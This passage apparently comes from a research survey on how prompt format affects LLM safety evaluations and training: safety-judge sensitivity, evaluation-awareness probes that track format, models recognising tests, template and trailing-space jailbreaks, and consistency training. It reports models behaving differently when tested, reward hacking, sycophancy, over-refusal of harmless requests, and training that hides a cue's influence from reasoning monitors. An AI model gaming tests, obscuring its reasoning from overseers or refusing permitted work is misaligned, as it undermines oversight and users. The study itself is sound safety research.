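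A judge's errors can differ between models even when the style is the same. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the apparent refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 39 percent of Vicuna's harmful responses, 26 percent of Llama 2's, and 8 percent of those from each of two OpenAI models. Such differences can put models in the wrong order, whereas identical errors would make their rates wrong but usually leave their order right.

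Comparisons of a model before and after safety training carry the same risk. If the training mainly taught the model to add apologies or disclaimers, some judges would label fewer responses harmful even if the harmful content had not changed.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge reads its own prompt as well as the response. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and changed the judge's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests, using twelve prompts with the same definition of harm. Some prompts asked the judge to assess each claim separately, while others asked for a single overall verdict. Some also gave the judge the role of a safety expert. Each combination had three wordings.

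DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the twelve prompts. Prompts of the same type, which differed only in wording, still gave rates up to 20.1 points apart, which is most of that range. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points.

The prompt also affected some rankings. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9 versus 5.8 percent) but a lower rate with another (15.0 versus 16.8 percent). DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, so large differences between models can persist when the wording changes.

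Much of the variation comes from copyright requests. The rate of responses judged harmful varied across the prompts by 39.6 points for these requests and by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the results are weaker evidence of instability on requests about weapons or crime. Zhang had no human labels for the responses and so could not determine which prompt was most accurate.

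Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that compare an agent's actions with a written safety policy. The researchers rewrote the policy, and three people confirmed that certain rewrites kept the same meaning. To separate the effect of a rewrite from random variation, they calculated

excess flip rate = P(flip after a rewrite) − P(flip on an identical rerun)

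where a flip is a change of verdict. For the four small judges, the excess was as high as 9.1 percentage points. Moving the policy's exceptions into a separate section at the front caused the most trouble for three of the four.

Weng and colleagues' conclusion that these judges cannot distinguish harmless rewrites from real changes to a policy seems too strong. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32 to 71 percent of the verdicts changed, nearly always from unsafe to safe. The judges were therefore responding to the policy's meaning, even though some also responded to its layout. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess verdict changes after the equivalent rewrites.

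Besides being swayed by irrelevant wording, safety judges can give too little weight to relevant information. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that 13 judges could learn from new information but rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions.

### Probes that confuse a format with a test

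Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, the result will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Researchers look for this recognition in a model's activations, often by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions tend to have fixed layouts, such as four answer options in a list, while users write more freely, so a probe can learn to detect the layout instead of the model's recognition of a test.

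In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built four sets of prompts, one for each combination of context and format, to separate their effects.

| Context | Benchmark format | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark |
| Ordinary use | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Users' original ShareGPT messages |

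The standard probe was trained on only two of these sets, the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT messages, so format and context always changed together. A second probe was trained on all four sets, which Devbunova calls paired training, so format no longer revealed the context. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Results in other layers were similar.

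| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual dialogue lines | Original ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired training | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly. Length doesn't explain this, because the probe's two training sets were closely matched in length. Formal tone doesn't explain it either. When ShareGPT messages were rewritten in academic language without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

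The 94.5 percent counts as an error because the messages originally came from users. But the rewriting often added four answer options. A careful human reader might also take such a prompt for a test question, so the probe's mistake was not unreasonable given the text.

Paired training greatly reduced the errors, which Devbunova interprets as recovery of a real signal about context. The result shows that the activations contain information separating the two contexts even when the format is the same. It is less clear that this information concerns being tested. All the ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT and all the evaluation prompts from other collections, so the probe may have learned to recognise the source. The paired probe classified every MuTual line as evaluation, although these opening lines of everyday dialogue contain little to suggest a test.

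Results on safety benchmarks strengthen this doubt. Neither probe classified any of 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers wrote these requests for testing. Either Llama did not recognise them as tests, or the probes had not learned a general signal of evaluation. A better check would train the paired probe on some collections and test it on others, with both formats in each.

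### Asking the models directly

Researchers can also ask a model whether a prompt comes from an evaluation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with many open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They reported AUROC, which measures how well scores separate two groups (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The best of 37 models scored 0.714 on a collection of chat transcripts. The best score on Devbunova's four sets was 0.622, and some models that had done fairly well on the transcripts dropped to about chance. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models classified most benchmark-style prompts as evaluation, including those that came from ordinary users, so their earlier success had depended largely on format.

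Nayan and colleagues argue that models also have a more stable internal signal. When the researchers reworded prompts from another dataset, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, but a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the reworded ones.

That score is less impressive than it seems because the dataset's two kinds of prompt are very easy to tell apart. The evaluation prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others are real requests from users. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a classifier that only counted words separated the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Rewording can change many of those words without changing the subject or kind of task, so the probe may still be relying on subject and task.

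### The prompts and whitespace behind a probe's score

Researchers build some probes from contrasting prompts instead of benchmarks. They average a model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use, subtract one average from the other, and use the resulting direction as the probe. Noël tested how much the result depends on the wording of these prompts by combining six descriptions of an evaluation with six descriptions of ordinary use, while keeping the task in each prompt the same.

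Some earlier work used such scores to test whether larger models are more aware of evaluations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on which of the 36 combinations produced the direction. It was positive for 21 and negative for 15. A researcher could therefore find that evaluation awareness rises or falls with size, depending on the wording they chose.

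Differences between the models explained only 0.8 percent of the variation in scores. The exact figure depends on four models from one family, but two other families also showed both positive and negative correlations. Averaging over about nine combinations might allow a reliable comparison, if models differ as much as earlier results suggested. Adding more test questions would help very little.

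The results also depended on technical choices that earlier papers had not reported, including which layers to use, whether to leave out whitespace-only tokens, and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. Across twelve versions of the method, these choices explained 27.5 percent of the variation, more than any other single factor. Whitespace can therefore change a measurement of a model's internal state even when the prompt's words stay the same.

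In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained a probe on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested the probe on benchmark prompts and real conversations, which it separated with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. Training on these pairs did not directly teach the probe to recognise benchmark layout, but differences in format between the benchmark prompts and the conversations could still have contributed to its score.

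The probe's scores correlated only weakly with whether the models mentioned being tested (rank correlations were below 0.19). Adding the evaluation direction to the activations still made Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models mention being tested more often.

### What the format problem means for safety tests

Models can often recognise tests, even if probes for evaluation awareness follow format. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to classify transcripts as evaluation or ordinary use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

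These scores may also depend partly on style. Among transcripts of ordinary use, differences in which model wrote the assistant's responses explained 11.25 percent of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. Every model that rated them judged those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like ordinary use. The evaluation transcripts also contained a larger share of short chats, and the ordinary ones a larger share of coding sessions. Li and colleagues did not rewrite the same conversations in different formats, so their results do not show how well the models could tell evaluations from ordinary use without such clues.

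The validity of a safety test may not depend on which clue a model uses. A model that refuses more often whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark will give misleading results, whether or not it has any wider understanding of testing. The format problem is more serious for anyone monitoring a model with a standard probe, because the probe may flag any multiple-choice question a user sends. The format problem also makes comparisons between models unreliable and leaves open whether a model would recognise a test written like an ordinary message.

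A model that recognises a test also does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Nayan and colleagues added statements to harmful HarmBench requests and used a language model to classify the responses of 35 models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered the average compliance rate by 4.8 points, while telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. If models behaved more safely only because they thought they were in a test, the second statement should not have lowered compliance. Both statements may simply have made the models more cautious.

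The choice of judge also affected the results of this experiment. When the language model judged the responses, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect of the added statement. Only one did when the researchers searched the same responses for key phrases instead.

A more direct experiment would present the same harmful requests in both benchmark and free-form layouts, and tell the model in half the prompts for each layout that the request is part of a test. If refusals changed with the layout but not with this statement, the model would probably be reacting to format. A change with the statement in both layouts would be better evidence that the model's belief that it is being tested affects its safety behaviour. Human reviewers would need to check a sample of responses from every condition, because the layout could also change the judge's errors.

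## Training models to behave the same across formats

Better judges and test sets can reveal that a model refuses a request in one layout and answers it in another, but removing the difference usually takes further training. Some training methods teach a model to respond the same way to many altered versions of a prompt, while others fix a single weakness, such as the effect of a trailing space. These methods change the model itself, unlike Any-Depth Alignment, which an operator can switch off.

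### Invariance and correctness

A model is invariant to a change of format if it responds the same way before and after the change. Depending on the study, this can mean the same words, the same answer or only the same decision to help or refuse.

A model can behave the same across formats and still respond wrongly. A model that always picks the first option in a multiple-choice test has a format spread of zero, and one that answers every harmful request in every layout is as invariant as one that refuses them all. A safe model must also respond differently to requests that look alike but mean different things, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person.

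*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes a method that asks a model the same question in several formats and uses the majority answer as the training target for all of them. Across 11 datasets, the model's answers agreed more often and average scores rose, including in prompt formats left out of training. But the method never uses the correct answers, so if a model gives the same wrong answer in seven of twelve formats, training pushes the other five towards it. Scores presumably rose because the majority answer was usually right.

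Developers who have correct answers can include them in the training objective. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) examines a method that minimises

L = λ₁C(x) + λ₂C(x′) + λ₃J(x, x′)

where x and x′ are two versions of a prompt, C is the ordinary training loss on the correct response, and J measures how far the model's output probabilities differ between the versions. The weights λ₁ to λ₃ set the balance between following instructions and agreeing across prompts. A simpler approach is to train on many versions without penalising disagreement. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), writing these versions by hand takes too much work, so recent studies have a model generate them.

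### Matching outputs or activations

In safety research, consistency training usually takes its targets from the model's own behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give a general objective that amounts to

L = mean of d(f(x), f(x′))

where x is a clean prompt, x′ is an altered version, f is the response or internal state that should stay the same, and d measures the difference. No term in this formula rewards a correct or safe response.

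One main variant matches outputs. Before training, researchers record the model's response y to the clean prompt. They then train the model to give y to the altered prompt, by minimising

L = −log p(y | x′)

The other variant matches activations, by minimising

L = mean of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x′) is the activations of the model in training, h₀(x) is those of the original model on the clean prompt, and the mean runs over layers and over the tokens that end both prompts. These usually include the closing tokens of the chat template, where other researchers have found refusal signals. A space added after the template would leave the two prompts without a shared ending, so activation matching in this form could not address Vicuna's trailing-space failure.

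In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues compared the variants on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They altered harmful requests with jailbreaks such as role-play or extra text. For training, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of jailbreaks and the share of harmless requests the models answered in two tests of over-refusal.

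| Model | Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildGuardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
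| Gemma 3 27B | Outputs | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |

Output matching prevented many more jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which resemble jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples of this kind to the training data, as developers normally do, would reduce these refusals. The two tests of over-refusal have only 86 and 105 requests, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The attack success rates combine jailbreak types used in training with new ones, so they don't show how well the training carried over to new types.

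Output matching and activation matching reduced sycophancy about equally well. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided it 67.8 percent of the time before training, 79.5 percent after output matching and 80.1 percent after activation matching. However, the two methods seem to change a model differently. In a smaller Gemma model, output matching moved the activations for clean and altered prompts further apart.

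A fixed set of target responses may teach a model their wording rather than a general rule. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, avoid fixed targets. The model in training writes its own response to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token as if it had received the clean prompt. For token yₜ, the difference is

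δₜ = log p(yₜ | x′) − log p₀(yₜ | x)

where p is the probability from the model in training, p₀ is the probability from the frozen copy, and both also depend on the earlier tokens of the response. Training reduces this difference.

Averaged over three models, this method reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for ordinary output matching. It also mostly preserved the models' abilities, whereas ordinary output matching in one case lowered the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 28 points. For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each model and used harmful requests left out of training. Their method resisted about 99 percent of the attacks. The size of its advantage is unclear because the abstract reports 87 percent as the ordinary method's success rate, while the introduction reports the same figure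 as the attacker's success rate.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested changes closer to those in Lin and colleagues' work. After output matching, a prefill no longer raised compliance with harmful requests in either the Llama or the Gemma model tested. Activation matching was not a workable defence, probably because a model reads from left to right. Its activations on the request are the same whether or not a prefill follows, so there is nothing to correct. An added space after the template is in effect a one-token prefill, so output matching is the more promising defence against it, though the paper did not test a space.

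They also applied output matching to models in which inoculation prompting had suppressed emergent misalignment. Afterwards, restoring the training prompt brought back almost no misalignment, and reworded or indirect versions had much less effect.

### Cues that still influence the answer

Output matching can stop a model from mentioning a cue without stopping the cue's influence. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on multiple-choice questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models on this cue and five others.

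Output matching made both models less likely to switch to the suggested answer when the prompt contained the cue used in training. With the other five cues, it also reduced switching in Llama but made no significant difference to gpt-oss on average. When a cue still changed the answer, both models' responses mentioned it less often than before. The target responses came from prompts without the cue, so training penalised any mention of it. If a layout still affected a model's decision after such training, people monitoring its reasoning might be less likely to notice.

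Imran and colleagues' alternative, rate matching, trains only on how often a chosen behaviour occurs. Each response to the altered prompt earns the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p and p₀ are the rates of the behaviour with the altered and clean prompts, and T is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Suppose a model follows a misleading cue 40 percent of the time and picks the same answer 5 percent of the time without it. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns 0.14.

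For the five cues left out of training, rate matching reduced switching in both models without significantly reducing mentions of any of them. However, it made gpt-oss mention the training cue less often. It also needs much more computing power per question, since the researchers sampled 128 responses to each version of a prompt.

Rate matching would suit research on formatting because it does not require identical responses. A model cannot refuse with the same text in chat and in JSON, but it can refuse equally often in both, provided the JSON format includes an option to refuse. Imran and colleagues suggest using the method across response formats, but they did not test this.

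### When consistency strengthens bad behaviour

If a model already misbehaves on clean prompts, consistency training may spread the misbehaviour to altered ones. Africa and Mani tested this with seven consistency methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The four kinds of misbehaviour included reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and reliance on spurious correlations (patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere).

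The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, after each of the two main variants.

| Misbehaviour | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs with activation matching. It fell in 7 of 20 with output matching, which could be due to chance.

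Another of the seven methods generated answers in three formats (ordinary text, step-by-step reasoning and JSON) and trained the model on an answer only if the ordinary version agreed with at least one of the others. This reduced emergent misalignment in 76 percent of runs but, like the other methods, increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it.

Africa and Mani argue that consistency training removes unstable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour. A sycophantic model praises the user in much the same way whatever the prompt, so its responses already agree, whereas reward hacking takes many forms. They found that the training responses produced by a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

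The sycophancy result is compatible with that of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave good responses to clean prompts before training. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on clean prompts, so the training targets contained the behaviour that training was supposed to remove. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions already trained as assistants. Training models on one of their own responses to each prompt, without choosing or revising it, did not increase sycophancy.

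Refusals weakened in 489 of 494 runs, and the average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so training for consistency may not be the cause. Either way, developers need to repeat their safety tests after consistency training.

Developers who want consistent refusals across formats also need to check the responses they use as training targets, because the ordinary wording does not always produce the safest response. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer harmful responses in Chinese than in the original English. Irpan and colleagues checked their targets by keeping only requests that the model had refused.

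### Training on an altered template

Lin and colleagues tried a much narrower remedy for the trailing space. They fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples from LIMA, a collection of general instructions and responses, adding a space before the examples for only one copy. When they added a space to the end of the template, the attack success rate was still 99 percent for the copy trained without the extra space, but 23 percent for the copy trained with it.

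The researchers also tested characters they had not used in training and found that other punctuation marks could still keep the model from refusing. The model had apparently learned how to continue after a space, not to refuse regardless of which character comes before its response. Developers who trained on one altered format at a time would have a long list of characters to cover.

In another experiment on Vicuna, researchers trained the model to resist misuse of its whole template. The attacks removed the template's control tokens, replaced the template with another developer's, or supplied an agreeable opening for the response. An attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase. By this measure, the three attacks succeeded 90.6, 52.3 and 98.5 percent of the time before training, compared with 5.6 percent for ordinary prompts. A safety judge put the rate for missing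 tokens at only 40.4 percent, so many of those responses without a refusal phrase were probably not harmful.

The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna on safe responses to such prompts, using 60 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing. After 20 passes through the training data, the three success rates were 0.0, 0.0 and 1.9 percent. After five passes, the replacement template still succeeded 35.3 percent of the time. Training and testing covered the same kinds of misuse, so the results do not show whether the protection extends to other kinds.

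Fine-tuning lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, from 6.28 to 6.02. The researchers consider this a significant loss because 6.28 is comparable to Llama-2-70B-Chat's score, while 6.02 is below that of the 7-billion-parameter version. But two remedies that required no fine-tuning also lowered the score and gave much less protection. Adding a safety reminder reduced it to 6.07, and changing how the model selects tokens reduced it to 5.93.

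### Leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model for a particular task can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that the damage depends on the prompt template. Developers usually use the same template for fine-tuning and deployment, but Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt (system text that tells the model to be helpful and safe) and adding one at deployment.

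The table gives attack success rates on 400 direct harmful requests. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Safety prompt in both | Safety prompt only at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | School mathematics | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | General instructions | 21.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Medical conversations | 3.8% | 1.5% |
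| GPT-3.5 Turbo | School mathematics | 27.0% | 4.5% |

Using the safety prompt only at deployment, rather than during fine-tuning as well, reduced ability only slightly. Llama scored 30.0 percent on school mathematics with the prompt only at deployment and 33.5 percent with it at both stages. Before fine-tuning, it scored 6.5 percent with the same prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two procedures differed by less than 1 point.

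Switching safety prompts between fine-tuning and deployment still weakened refusals noticeably. A safety prompt probably loses its effect when a model sees it only with examples that don't call for a refusal. This resembles the results from fine-tuning on lists and poems.

Lyu and colleagues also wrote 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. After fine-tuning on mathematics with the safety prompt, Llama's attack success rate on these was 38 percent. Adding 2,483 refusal examples lowered it to 12 percent, although the same examples almost eliminated harmful responses to direct requests. When the safety prompt was left out of fine-tuning, the rate was 5 percent without the refusal examples and 4 percent with them.

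This remedy relies on the model still behaving somewhat differently with different templates. The new ability carries over from one template to another, but much of the damage to refusals does not. If the model behaved the same with every template, the damage might carry over too. Developers therefore need models that are unaffected by irrelevant features of a template but still respond to its safety instructions.

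### Safety examples in the same style

When fine-tuning data have a uniform style, Xiao and colleagues add refusal examples in that style. Their method, SafeStyle, puts 50 such examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning changed the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by, for harmful requests in the same style as the fine-tuning data.

| Protection | Lists | Poems | News stories | Legal documents |
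|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 |
| Refusal examples in mixed styles | −3.2 | +16.6 | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| Safety prompt only at deployment | +2.0 | +11.2 | +17.2 | +31.0 |
| Small changes to the first tokens | +0.5 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| Refusal examples in the same style | −3.6 | −1.5 | −8.2 | −8.6 |

Matching the style of the refusal examples made little difference for lists but a large difference for poems, where examples in mixed styles still left an increase of 16.6 points. The safety prompt was much less effective than in Lyu and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the fine-tuning data and the harmful requests shared a strong style that remained when the template changed.

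The fourth row shows Qi and colleagues' method, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a response. It also protected refusals well, but the model learned three of the four styles less well. For lists, its response-quality score rose by 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for SafeStyle.

Xiao and colleagues also tested SafeStyle on styles not used in training. After unprotected fine-tuning on legal documents, Llama's attack success rate on the original harmful requests, in various styles, rose by 52.3 points. With SafeStyle it fell by 0.9 points, and with the same number of refusal examples in mixed styles it fell by 0.5. Some refusal examples were necessary, but matching their style to the fine-tuning data made little difference for requests in other styles. A developer who knows the fine-tuning style can therefore protect against the risk it creates with little effort.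 Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the method protects against an unfamiliar token or a broken template.

### Stock refusals and over-refusal

The wording of refusal examples also affects how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock phrase, such as an apology and a statement that the model cannot help, and a reason for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, varying only the wording of the refusals.

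The table shows the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests and safe XSTest requests that two of the models answered.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Mistral-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reason | 2% | 39% | 1% | 49% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 2% | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Stock phrase only | 3% | 48% | 5% | 56% |
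| Reason only | 2% | 71% | 4% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% | 80% | 6% | 83% |

Removing the stock phrase that opened refusals in the training data greatly reduced over-refusal. According to Kim and Kim, identical openings teach a model to associate refusal with alarming words rather than with the meaning of the request. A reason that names the requested action gives the model more information about why the request is harmful. Moving the stock phrase to the end also helped, even though the reasons stayed the same.

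Training on reasons alone sometimes reduced safety slightly. On another set of harmful requests, Mistral complied with none after training on a stock phrase and a reason, 6 percent after training on reasons only, and 8 percent when those reasons named the requested action. On four sets of jailbreaks, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on reasons with the stock phrase, with average attack success rates of 20 and 21 percent for Llama and 15 and 16 percent for Mistral.

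Counting refusal phrases would misjudge a model trained this way, because a response that only explains why an act is illegal and dangerous contains no such phrases.

Kim and Kim's results also suggest a possible reason for the over-refusal that Irpan and colleagues found. Output matching trains a model to repeat its own refusals, which often begin with stock phrases. In Irpan and colleagues' examples, Gemini gave stock refusals after output matching and explained more after activation matching. Activation matching also usually caused less over-refusal. Researchers could test whether stock refusals cause the over-refusal by replacing them with refusals that give specific reasons before output matching.
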